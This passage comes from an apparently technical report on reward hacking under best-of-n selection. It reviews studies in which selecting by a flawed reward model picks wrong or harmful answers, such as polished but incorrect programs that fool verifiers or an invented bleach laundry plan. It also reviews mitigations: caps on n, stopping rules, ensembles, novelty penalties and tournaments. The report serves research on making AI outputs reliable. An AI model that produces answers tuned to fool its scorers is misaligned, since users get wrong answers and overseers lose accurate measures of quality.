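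Flipping a quarter of the labels probably makes them noisier than real human labels. Two people who each err independently on 25% of comparisons would agree on 62.5%, while the researchers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed on 73%.

Reward hacking appeared even with clean labels and was stronger with noisy ones. In those runs, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed almost flat as n grew. In other runs, the true reward fell from the second sample onward and no setting of any of the three rules helped, so the best choice was n = 1 or λ = 0, which means not using the scorer. A few runs showed reward grokking, a sudden rise in reward only at large n. The team left its cause to future work.

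The rise and fall was clearer for proxies trained on less data. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a poorly trained proxy gives a misleading early gain, while a better-trained proxy's errors appear immediately. This seems at odds with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. Neither team tested Khalaf and colleagues' explanation.

### Where a simulated truth can mislead

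A proxy trained on a gold model's labels also learns that model's mistakes. If the gold model gives extra points to long, neatly numbered answers, the proxy will too, and the gold score will rise as best-of-n selects more of them. In the red wine example, a gold model with this fault might rate the bleach answer highly, and the experiment would then show no overoptimization. This is a realistic worry, since the reward models of Stiennon and colleagues undervalued shorter summaries compared with human judges.

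Errors that the proxy and gold models share make the simulated decline too small, but other features of the design can make it too large. The proxies are often far smaller than the models whose answers they score, such as 44 million parameters against 1.4 billion, and selection with a weak proxy overoptimizes sooner. The gold model can also mis-score the selected answers. At n = 60,000, these answers may be unlike anything in its training data, so part of the measured decline could come from its own error.

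The labels are also unusually clean. Gao and colleagues' gold model always marked the higher-scoring answer as better, even when the two scores were nearly equal, whereas people disagree most on close calls. They tried sampling the labels with probabilities based on the score gap, but the results were noisier, so they returned to the fixed rule. Khalaf and colleagues flipped some labels, which adds disagreement, but at the same rate for easy and hard pairs. Neither version reproduces a systematic human error, such as a preference for confident answers, that a proxy could learn and a gold model could share.

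## Experiments on answers that can be checked, and rules for capping n

A gold reward model may share the proxy's mistakes, but the answer key to a mathematics exercise doesn't. A program can compare a final number with the key, or run code against tests, without using the proxy's score. This takes so few resources that researchers can check every answer in a pool of thousands. The selector chooses by reward-model score without access to the key, as it would for a user's new problem, and the researchers then check whether the chosen answer is correct.

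Checking final answers is also imperfect. A solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and the checking program can miss the final answer in a correct solution. A right-or-wrong grade also doesn't show how harmful a mistake is. Still, there is little reason to expect these faults to favor the same answers as a reward model does.

### Verifiers that can be fooled

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) reported an early case of accuracy falling at large n. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a verifier model to predict the label. At test time the verifier picked the best of n new solutions. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose until about 400 solutions per problem and then began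 to fall. They suggested that a long enough search finds solutions that fool the verifier. They used 100 solutions in most tests, since that gave most of the benefit.

For code, the selector can often run tests. But tests are usually incomplete, so some wrong programs pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) worked out the consequences of these false positives in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. Suppose a system samples programs until one passes. If a share p of the programs is correct, every correct program passes, and a share f of the wrong ones passes too, then the share of correct programs among those that pass is

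p / (p + (1 − p)·f).

If 10% of a model's programs are correct (p) and 5% of its incorrect programs pass the tests (f), then 69% of the programs that pass are correct. More sampling makes it likelier that some program passes, but it can't raise the 69%, so the model can't match a stronger one that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt. On two programming benchmarks, weaker models also produced more false positives, so the ceiling was lowest for the models that seemed to have the most to gain from resampling.

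With a pass-or-fail verifier, accuracy on one problem levels off at this ceiling and doesn't decline. A decline appears once a wrong program is worse than no program and some problems are harder than others. In an invented example, the model is right 50% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half. In both halves, 5% of wrong programs pass the verifier. A correct program is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and giving up 0.

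| Maximum number of attempts | Average value per problem |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.17 |
| 64 | −0.03 |

Four attempts are enough to solve most of the solvable problems. After that, nearly all the new programs that pass are wrong answers to the unsolvable ones. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts could be below 10 under assumptions they considered realistic.

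### Sixty-five pairings of scorer and task

Gui and colleagues ran the widest search for declines with learned reward models. They used a public data set with 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts per task. The five tasks were mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), instructions that a program can check (IFEval) and short Python exercises (MBPP+). The answers came from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Thirteen reward models scored all the answers, giving 65 pairings of reward model and task.

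The four top-scoring answers were at least as accurate as the full set of 32 in 59 pairings. They were less accurate in the other six, all of which were on MBPP+.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
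| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise and then fall. The last four models ordered random pairs of programs less accurately than chance, so selection hurt from the second sample on. These scorers failed on ordinary answers, which is not really overoptimization. Even Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, failed this way.

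The wrong programs that won were more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, more likely to be valid Python and more likely to include a documentation string. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or assertions, which would help expose a mistake. These are correlations in one shared pool of answers, so they don't establish what the reward models responded to.

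The result also depended on which model wrote the answers. The four programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13 points better than average when Llama-3-8B had written them and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku had. The other five reward models in the table also helped with some models' answers and hurt with others'. A budget that is safe for one reference model may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same scorer and task.

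### A scorer that saw only the answer

Gui and colleagues also ran a more controlled test at larger budgets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, and four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. When the reward models saw the question, none showed a clear decline in accuracy as n grew. Without the question, one of them, Tulu-3 8B, reached its best accuracy at n = 4 and lost 6.0 points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

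The answer-only test changed two things that could explain this result. It removed the question, which a scorer presumably needs to judge the answer, and it put the answer in the user's place, although reward models learn from conversations in which a user asks and an assistant replies. To separate these effects, the team added two controls that kept the normal layout. One replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", and the other used the question from a different problem.

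| Input to the scorer | Tulu: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu: best n | Tulu: points lost by n = 256 | Skywork Qwen3-4B: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 | 81% |
| Answer alone, in the user's place | 58% | 4 | 6.0 | 80% |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 | 79% |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 | 64% |

Only the 6.0 loss in the table is clearly different from zero. The decline disappeared with the placeholder, even though Tulu still lacked the question, so the missing question can't be the whole cause. The unusual layout probably contributed. A wrong question damaged the ranking more than no question, perhaps because a written solution to a math problem usually reveals what the problem was.

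Tulu's calibration curve turned down near the 75th percentile in the answer-only test, so the decline didn't come from a few outliers, and it took only a few samples to show up. The 1% of answers that Tulu scored highest were shorter than the rest and less likely to put the final result in a box, the standard format for these problems. The grading program looks for that box, so part of the measured decline may come from solutions it couldn't parse.

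None of the eight GSM8K conditions showed a clear decline. All eight curves peaked at n = 32 or earlier and then lost at most 0.7 points, but a flat, noisy curve will usually peak somewhere in the middle, so these peaks are weak evidence of overoptimization. They do suggest that increasing the number of samples from 32 to 256, which takes eight times the computation, gave no improvement.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

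Yano and colleagues tested much larger budgets, using a public collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, MiniF2F (formal proofs) and CodeContests (programming contests). The researchers scored the answers with six reward models and simulated best-of-n by drawing from each pair's answers.

Their theory predicts a decline when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread. In the three settings for which they report score statistics, correct answers had the higher average with all six scorers, and wrong answers had the wider spread in 16 of the 18 combinations of setting and scorer. Problem by problem, both conditions held in 71% of cases. If scores followed normal distributions, as the theory's simplest version assumes, a decline would be the usual outcome.

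The average over all problems nevertheless kept rising up to the largest budget, for each of the four scorers in their published table.

| Scorer | Accuracy at n = 32 | Accuracy at n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% |

Multiplying the computation by 256 raised average accuracy by between 3 and 6 points, but accuracy on some problems got much worse. On those that the team classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the smallest scorer fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Part of that fall comes from choosing the problems because their accuracy declined. At n = 8,192, the highest-scoring answer in the pool of 10,000 is selected more than half of the time, so accuracy on a problem ends up near 0% or near 100% depending on whether that one answer is correct. A group chosen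 for declining accuracy will therefore contain the problems where it was wrong.

### Whether declines are rare or expected

Much of the gap between one clear decline in 65 pairings and a predicted decline on 71% of problems comes from what each team counted. Gui and colleagues averaged over hundreds of prompts before looking for a decline, while the 71% refers to individual problems. In the data of Yano and colleagues, average accuracy rises slowly because gains on some problems outweigh losses on others. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would therefore see no overoptimization, even if a user who keeps asking the kind of question on which accuracy falls would see a lot of it.

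The budgets also differ by a factor of up to 256. With 32 answers per prompt, a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores can lower accuracy by at most about 3 points, but it could dominate the results at n = 1,000. The 65 pairings are therefore good evidence about small budgets but provide almost no evidence about budgets of thousands of samples.

However, the 71% figure probably overstates the danger. Selection depends only on the upper end of the score distribution, but a wide spread can also come from very low scores, which are never selected. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail with all six scorers. On the one combination of model and benchmark examined, a normal distribution also failed a standard test of fit in more than half of cases for most scorers, and skewed distributions generally fitted better.

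The choice of scorer matters at least as much. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 graded answers to each GSM8K question from three small models. They selected among the answers with OASST, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model with which Huang and colleagues had seen best-of-n decline, and with the newer Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B.

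| Reference model | OASST: change in accuracy, n = 1 to n = 256 | Skywork: change in accuracy, n = 1 to n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 points | +23.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST, accuracy eventually fell for all three models while the average score of the selected answers kept rising. With Skywork, the largest budget gave a large gain for two of the models. The same weak scorer helped Gemma but harmed Qwen, whose answers it could not improve at any n. So the number of declines depends as much on the scorers and models tested as on best-of-n itself. All the answers in these three studies came from small or older models, so the studies don't show how often accuracy declines with the strongest current models.

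### A cap fitted on graded answers

A developer who has many graded answers can pick the best n from the curve, but the noise that creates a false peak can also make a cap look useful when it isn't. To avoid this, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each pairing in half. If the top four answers were no worse than average on one half, they kept n = 32. Otherwise, they chose the best cap from eight values between 1 and 32 and measured the gain from that cap on the other half. They then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

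Over all 65 pairings, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 points compared with always using 32 samples. It raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six bad pairings and, as intended, by almost nothing on the rest. About four-fifths of the gain came from the four reward models whose best budget was 1, which means the developer should stop using those models to select answers.

Soft best-of-n on score ranks, with its strength tuned on the same half of the data, also gained 9.2 points on the bad pairings. Ordinary ranking accuracy would have flagged most of these pairings too, since none of the six exceeded 54%. The top-four test should be more useful when a scorer ranks well overall and fails only at the top. In one of the team's simulations, a scorer had 83% ranking accuracy, but true reward peaked at n = 32 and then fell by 0.6 standard deviations. No real pairing showed this pattern.

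The procedure needs about 8,000 graded answers for each half of a task, which is easy when a program does the grading but expensive when people do. The cap also gives no guarantee for n above 32, the size of the pools.

### A stopping rule without an answer key

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no grades. It estimates from the scores alone when wrong answers will start to win.

1. Draw 32 answers to the user's prompt and score them.
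2. Fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores, and treat the curve with the higher average as the correct answers.
3. If the lower curve has the wider spread, calculate the crossover scale n* from the two averages and spreads.
4. Stop once the number of answers has reached n*. Otherwise draw more and refit, up to the planned budget. Return the highest-scoring answer so far.

At a planned budget of 8,192, the rule saved between 21% and 32% of the computation with the four scorers in the table above. Accuracy over all problems hardly changed for the three Skywork models and rose by 0.7 points for the fourth. At smaller budgets the rule sometimes lowered accuracy by up to 0.4 points. The much cruder measure of halving the budget to 4,096 does almost as well, saving 50% of the computation and lowering accuracy by between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

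On the problems classed as reward hacking, the rule raised accuracy at n = 8,192 by 2 to 6 points. With the smallest scorer, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 7.9%, half of the 15.8% that plain best-of-32 achieves on the same problems. The gap is unsurprising because accuracy usually peaks before n*. Yano and colleagues report a clearer benefit with another scorer, RAMO, which overoptimized especially often. They also found that their rule matched or beat five versions of an earlier stopping method at equal computation.

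Step 2 is the weak point because the scores don't show which group is correct. The team found that wrong answers had the higher average score in 11% of cases. The spreads also pointed the wrong way, so that stopping could do harm, in only 1.4%. But this check used the true grades of the answers, so it doesn't show that the two fitted curves correspond to right and wrong answers. The curves might instead separate long answers from short ones.

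If wrong answers have both a higher average score and a wider spread of scores, the rule never stops early. It then behaves like ordinary best-of-n and would give no protection with a scorer that prefers wrong programs in this way. Gui and colleagues also tried to use the spread of the top scores alone to predict where a cap would help, but the prediction was worse than chance. The stopping rule uses more information than that, but it still relies only on the shape of the score distribution.

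### One graded answer per prompt

Schweisthal and colleagues consider a developer who has one graded answer per prompt, for example from user feedback, and can draw more ungraded answers from the model. Their method estimates how well best-of-n would have performed for every n without any more grading.

Best-of-n returns an answer at score quantile u about n·u^(n−1) times as often as a single sample does. This ratio gives the weight for each graded answer, and the ungraded answers show where the graded one ranks. At n = 4, a graded answer at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 2.9 and one at the median gets 0.5. The weighted average of the grades estimates the accuracy of best-of-4.

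That average is very noisy at large n, because almost every graded answer gets a weight near zero. The method therefore adds a model that predicts the grade from the score. For each prompt, the estimate is

(predicted grade of the best-of-n winner) + weight · (actual grade − predicted grade).

The second term removes the predictor's bias on average, even when the predictor is bad, and when the predictor is good, both the term and the noise are small. The predictor alone would be a poor guide. With OASST and Gemma, it was wrong by nearly 10 points at n = 256, even though it was fitted on 3,500 other GSM8K questions.

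The developer could now pick the n with the highest estimate. A more careful method is to calculate a lower confidence bound on each n's improvement over n = 1, adjusted for comparing many budgets at once. The developer then picks the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is positive. Schweisthal and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, with 3,973 graded answers and budgets up to 256, and repeated each test 100 times.

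| Scorer and reference model | Always n = 256 | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 points | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | +23.7 | +22.9 | +20.6 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | +15.9 | +15.1 | +14.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | +3.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |

The lower bound avoided losses of 0.5 and 1.3 points with the weak scorer, but gave up between 0.9 and 3.1 points with the good one. Across these six cases, it lost more than it saved. It would look better with scorers like those that caused a 17-point loss on MBPP+, where it has not yet been tested.

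The protection is also weaker than the theory predicts. The theorem allows harm in about 5% of cases once there are enough graded answers, but with OASST the careful rule picked a harmful budget in 12% of runs for Llama and 14% for Qwen. Picking the budget with the highest estimate was harmful in 53% and 73% of runs. At n = 256, the 3,973 graded answers carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, so the confidence intervals are often too narrow. Allowing budgets up to 512 raised the careful rule's harm rates to 24% and 33%.

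## Tests of penalties for uncertain or unusual answers

A cap on n limits how far selection can go, but it also limits the search for good answers. A developer can instead keep n large and lower the scores of suspicious answers. An answer may be suspicious because its score is uncertain, for example when several reward models score it differently. It may also be suspicious because it is unlike what the reference model usually writes, since reward models tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar text. The two problems often occur together, but reward models can also give similar scores to a very unusual answer or different scores to an ordinary one.

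### Several scorers instead of one

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. If their errors are independent, they are unlikely to all overrate the same bad answer. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested two conservative ways of combining an ensemble's scores. The first uses the lowest score, and the second uses the mean minus a multiple of the variance (the average squared difference between each score and the mean).

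Here are invented scores from three reward models for two of the red wine answers. The last column subtracts the variance once.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful washing, with a warning | 1.7, 1.9, 2.0 | 1.87 | 1.7 | 1.85 |
| Bleach plan, if the models disagree | 0.3, 2.7, 4.2 | 2.40 | 0.3 | −0.18 |
| Bleach plan, if all the models like neat lists | 2.3, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.47 | 2.3 | 2.45 |

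When the models disagree about the bleach plan, the plain mean still selects it, but both conservative rules select the careful washing. When all three models share the fault, none of the rules helps, because all the models' scores are too high and close together.

Coste and colleagues treated a stronger reward model's scores as the truth and found that the conservative rules nearly eliminated the decline in those scores under best-of-n, even with noisy training labels. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members can share errors. Shared errors are unsurprising when the members learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same pretrained model. Ensembles also take more compute, since every member has to score every candidate. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls them impractical because good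 reward models are expensive to train, so organizations typically train only one per domain.

### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (ICLR 2026) proposes a penalty that needs only one reward model. It adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, where researchers sometimes encourage "curiosity" by adding a small network's prediction error to a program's reward. A large error suggests that the situation is new. The paper's method, called caution, subtracts the error instead.

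1. The reference model answers a set of training questions. Nobody grades the answers.
2. The first 10 layers of the reward model turn each answer into a list of numbers, its internal features.
3. A separate, lightweight network, the predictor, learns to produce the same features from the text.
4. For a new question, the system measures the predictor's squared error on each candidate, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the candidate's score.

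The predictor was trained only on typical answers, so it should make larger errors on unusual ones. The system puts scores and errors on a common scale before combining them. The penalty requires two extra network passes per answer, which use about as much compute as the original scoring.

The prediction error measures how unusual an answer's reward-model features are, though the team describes it as a measure of uncertainty. The predictor is trained without grades, so it can't learn which unusual answers the reward model overrates.

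When the team replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, as in the original curiosity method, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9%. More accurate predictors also selected slightly worse answers. The team's explanation is that a very good predictor reproduces the features of unusual answers too, so its error no longer distinguishes them.

### The linear-case theorem

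The team proved a guarantee for a simplified case. Each answer is a list of normally distributed features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of some of them. The reward model weights the relevant features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones.

As in the second winner's curse example, suppose that the relevant and irrelevant parts of the score are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average quality of 1.77, while a perfect scorer would reach 2.51. At every n, best-of-n reaches 1/√2, or 71%, of this ideal. The ideal grows roughly like √(2·log n), so the shortfall grows too.

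With the right λ, penalized selection falls short of the ideal by less than a constant for every n, so its quality approaches 100% of the ideal as n grows. If there is one irrelevant feature and the penalty measures it perfectly, the constant is about 0.80. Plain best-of-n falls short by that much at about n = 200, so the theorem guarantees an advantage for the penalty only at larger n. The bound gets worse with more irrelevant features. With 16 of them, each varying as much as the one in the example, the guaranteed advantage would start only at astronomically large n, even if the irrelevant part of the score still had a standard deviation of 1.

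In the theorem's setting, the true quality of best-of-n never declines and caution only makes it rise faster, so the theorem isn't really about overoptimization. The proof also assumes that the irrelevant features are absent from the predictor's training answers but present in the candidates. In the experiments, the same model wrote the training answers and the candidates, so irrelevant features that vary in the candidates probably varied in both.

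### Caution on three tasks

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per question, and a reward model from the OASST project scored them. The team trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on 500 harder problems from MATH and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH, best n | MATH, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
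|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline. The team's main reported gain of 15.5% is relative and compares caution at its best n with the plain reward model at n = 512. When both use n = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. If the developer can find the best n for the plain reward model, the gain from caution at its own best n is 3.3 points.

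On the other two tasks, the penalty worked better without the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model was so poor that using it at all halved accuracy at n = 512. The penalty is also a proxy, and when the team selected by the penalty alone, accuracy on all three tasks fell 1 to 2 points from its peak, though part of that fall is probably noise.

The weight λ affects accuracy, and the best value depends on the scorer. In a separate run on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2% at λ = 0, 72.5% at 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. The team labels λ = 1 as the penalty alone, so the experiments apparently weighted the score by 1 − λ and the penalty by λ. The published formula instead subtracts λ times the error from the score, so these values of λ may not carry over to it.

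Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a fixed format, and the team reports that the penalty favors answers in that format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. But the team notes that many badly formatted answers to easy problems contain the correct number. If the grading program needs the format to find the answer, rejecting these answers raises measured accuracy without improving the mathematics.

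The main results use one small reference model and one weak reward model. A test with a strong reward model would better measure how much the penalty hurts answer quality, because the penalty could remove more good answers in that case.

### Similarity to the other candidates

An unusual answer can also be recognized by comparing it with the other candidates, which requires no training. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add each candidate's average similarity to the pool to its score:

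adjusted score(y) = score(y) + β · (1/n) · Σ similarity(y, y′),

where the sum runs over all n candidates y′. At β = 0 this is ordinary best-of-n. As β grows, it approaches minimum Bayes risk selection, which ignores the reward model and returns the candidate most similar to the others.

Here is the rule with β = 5, applied to the five red wine answers. The similarities are invented; identical texts would have a similarity of 1.

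| Answer | Score | Average similarity | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blot, then cold wash | 1.1 | 0.70 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a warning | 1.9 | 0.68 | 5.3 |
| Dry cleaner | 0.3 | 0.54 | 3.0 |
| Hot wash | −0.6 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Long plan that ends in bleach | 2.4 | 0.50 | 4.9 |

The bleach plan has the highest score but resembles the other answers least, so the careful answer with the warning wins for any β between about 2.8 and 40. The bleach plan wins below that range, and the plain cold wash wins above it.

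Jinnai and colleagues proved that the average similarity between an answer y and the pool measures the Wasserstein distance from the reference model. This distance is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Turning the pool into a system that always returns y requires moving all the probability to y, so the effort is the average dissimilarity between y and the pool.

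They prefer this distance to KL divergence because KL divergence ignores meaning. It treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as different outputs, while a similarity measure treats them as nearly the same. In most cases, the KL penalty they tested didn't improve on best-of-n.

To check the idea, the researchers drew 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured similarity as the cosine between text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The correlation between an answer's average similarity and its distance from the center of the pool was −0.85 when they described each answer by 10 numbers. This relationship nearly follows from the definitions, because an answer's average cosine similarity depends only on how well its embedding lines up with the pool's average embedding.

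The main tests used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Two language models wrote up to 128 answers per prompt. Three weak reward models served as proxies, and a stronger one, Eurus, stood in for the true reward. The proxies' rankings correlated with those of Eurus at only 0.32 to 0.40 on average. Jinnai and colleagues report that their rule outperformed both best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk selection in many settings. But Eurus is an imperfect measure of the true reward, as its decline on Python exercises in the tests of Gui and colleagues showed.

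With cosine similarity, the computation this method needs grows only in proportion to n. A program can embed each answer once, average the n embeddings and compare each answer with the average, which gives exactly the same result as comparing every pair. The usual objection to the method is the number of pairs, which is n(n−1)/2 for n answers, or 8,128 at n = 128 and about 524,000 at n = 1,024. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls the method impractical at even moderate n for this reason, which is true if a neural network has to compare each pair.

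### Best-of-Tails

A fixed penalty applies the same degree of caution to every prompt. Hsu and colleagues designed Best-of-Tails to set the degree of caution for each prompt from the pattern of that prompt's highest scores. The method first scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

1. Take the K highest scores, where K is about √n, and the next score below them.
2. Measure each score's gap to the maximum possible score of 1. For each of the K scores, take the logarithm of (gap of the next score below) / (its own gap). The average of these logarithms, κ, is called the Hill estimate.
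3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median of κ over all prompts.
4. Give each answer the weight (1 + (α − 1)·score/λ)^(1/(α−1)) and choose one at random in proportion to its weight.

The weights are exponential when α is close to 1, as in soft best-of-n, and linear in the score when α is 2. Hsu and colleagues equate the linear case with InferenceTimePessimism, a cautious selection rule from Huang and colleagues. At λ = 0.1, an answer with a score of 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0.5 under the exponential weights, but only 1.7 times as likely under the linear ones.

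Hsu and colleagues call a score distribution heavy-tailed when many answers score close to the maximum, and they recommend caution in such cases. Earlier in this report, heavy tails meant rare but enormous errors. The invented cases below illustrate the rule with n = 16 and κ₀ = 0.4.

| Five highest scores | κ | α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56, 0.54, 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.15 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.67 |
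| 0.95, 0.55, 0.54, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.61 |

The rule leads to bold selection on the first prompt and cautious selection on the other two. On the third prompt, one answer scores far above the rest, but the scores alone can't show whether it is excellent or harmful. Because κ₀ is the median, α is also above 1.5 on about half of the prompts, however good or bad the reward model is.

The estimate is also noisy. Its relative error is roughly 1/√K, or 35% at n = 64 and 18% at n = 1,024. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that it can vary a lot below 50 samples and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters.

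Best-of-Tails was tested on GSM8K, MATH and college questions from MMLU, with three reference models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. In the reported results, best-of-n and soft best-of-n gained accuracy at first and then lost it, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than InferenceTimePessimism without the decline seen in best-of-n and soft best-of-n. It beat all the other methods in some combinations, but only matched best-of-n or InferenceTimePessimism in others. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, with a reward model as the ground truth.

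The comparison with InferenceTimePessimism may be unfair. The original algorithm's cutoff makes it greedy when its penalty is small. But in the formula that Hsu and colleagues give for it, an answer's weight is proportional to its score, so an answer with a score of 0.9 is at most 1.8 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0.5. If the experiments used this version, that could explain why InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early.

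### What each method needs

| Method | Extra models | Extra training | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several reward models | Each member, on human comparisons | Number of members, and a weight if using the variance |
| Caution | One predictor | The predictor, on ungraded answers | λ and the number of layers |
| Average similarity | One embedding model | None | β |
| Best-of-Tails | None | None | λ, κ₀ and K |

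Only the ensemble needs more human comparisons or more training on the same ones, but every method has at least one setting that takes some graded answers to choose well. A developer could also use those answers to cap n, so a penalty should have to beat best-of-n at its best value of n. Caution beat that baseline by 3.3 points on GSM8K.

### The cost of rejecting rare excellent answers

The main objection to these penalties is that an excellent answer can be as unusual as a terrible one. In the red wine example, the similarity rule would give the bleach plan the same adjusted score if it were a clever method that no other candidate had found. The ensemble is less prone to this problem because it penalizes disagreement among reward models, but they may well disagree about original answers too.

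Whether the penalty helps depends on how often the rejected answers are good and on the quality of the answers that replace them. Suppose the ordinary answer that replaces an unusual one has a quality of 8, and the unusual high-scoring answers have a quality of either 10 or 0. The penalty raises average quality unless more than 80% of those unusual answers have a quality of 10. If ordinary answers have a quality of only 3, the penalty lowers average quality when more than 30% do. Penalties should therefore be most harmful on hard problems, where the typical answer is wrong.

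The published averages don't show how often the penalty replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. On GSM8K at n = 512, best-of-n was right on 81.1% of questions with the penalty and 71.5% without it. The penalty could have corrected 9.6% of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected 28.5% and spoiled 18.9%. On the harder MATH problems, where no selection rule got above 14%, the penalty still did slightly better than the plain reward model, so there is no sign of net harm. But that reward model was weak, and a weak reward model rarely finds the excellent answers that a penalty could remove.

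The closest evidence with a strong scorer is the GSM8K comparison by Huang and colleagues. Their rule limits reliance on the scorer but does not check how unusual an answer is. With ARMO-RM as the scorer, the rule gained less than best-of-n for all four reference models. A team with graded pools of answers could measure the harm from penalizing unusual answers by counting the questions on which the penalty replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

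## Tests of tournaments, voting and confidence scores

The penalties in the last section correct a reward model's score. Other selection rules don't use a reward model. A language model can compare the candidates with each other, or the system can count how many candidates reach the same final answer. The system can also use the probabilities that the reference model computed while writing them.

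### Knockout tournaments

In a knockout tournament, the system pairs up the n candidates at random. A judge, usually a language model, reads both answers in a pair and picks one. The winners go on to the next round until one answer is left. With 32 candidates this takes five rounds and 31 matches.

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, and a the probability that the judge picks the correct answer from a mixed pair. The winner of a match is correct if both answers were, which has probability p², or if only one was and the judge picked it. The share of correct answers after one round is therefore

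p′ = p² + 2p(1−p)a.

If 30% of the candidates are correct and the judge is right 70% of the time, the share of correct candidates grows over five rounds to 38%, 48%, 58%, 68% and finally 76%. The judge can also compare each pair several times and go with the majority. If those judgments are independent, three per match raise the final share to 90%, and five raise it to 96%.

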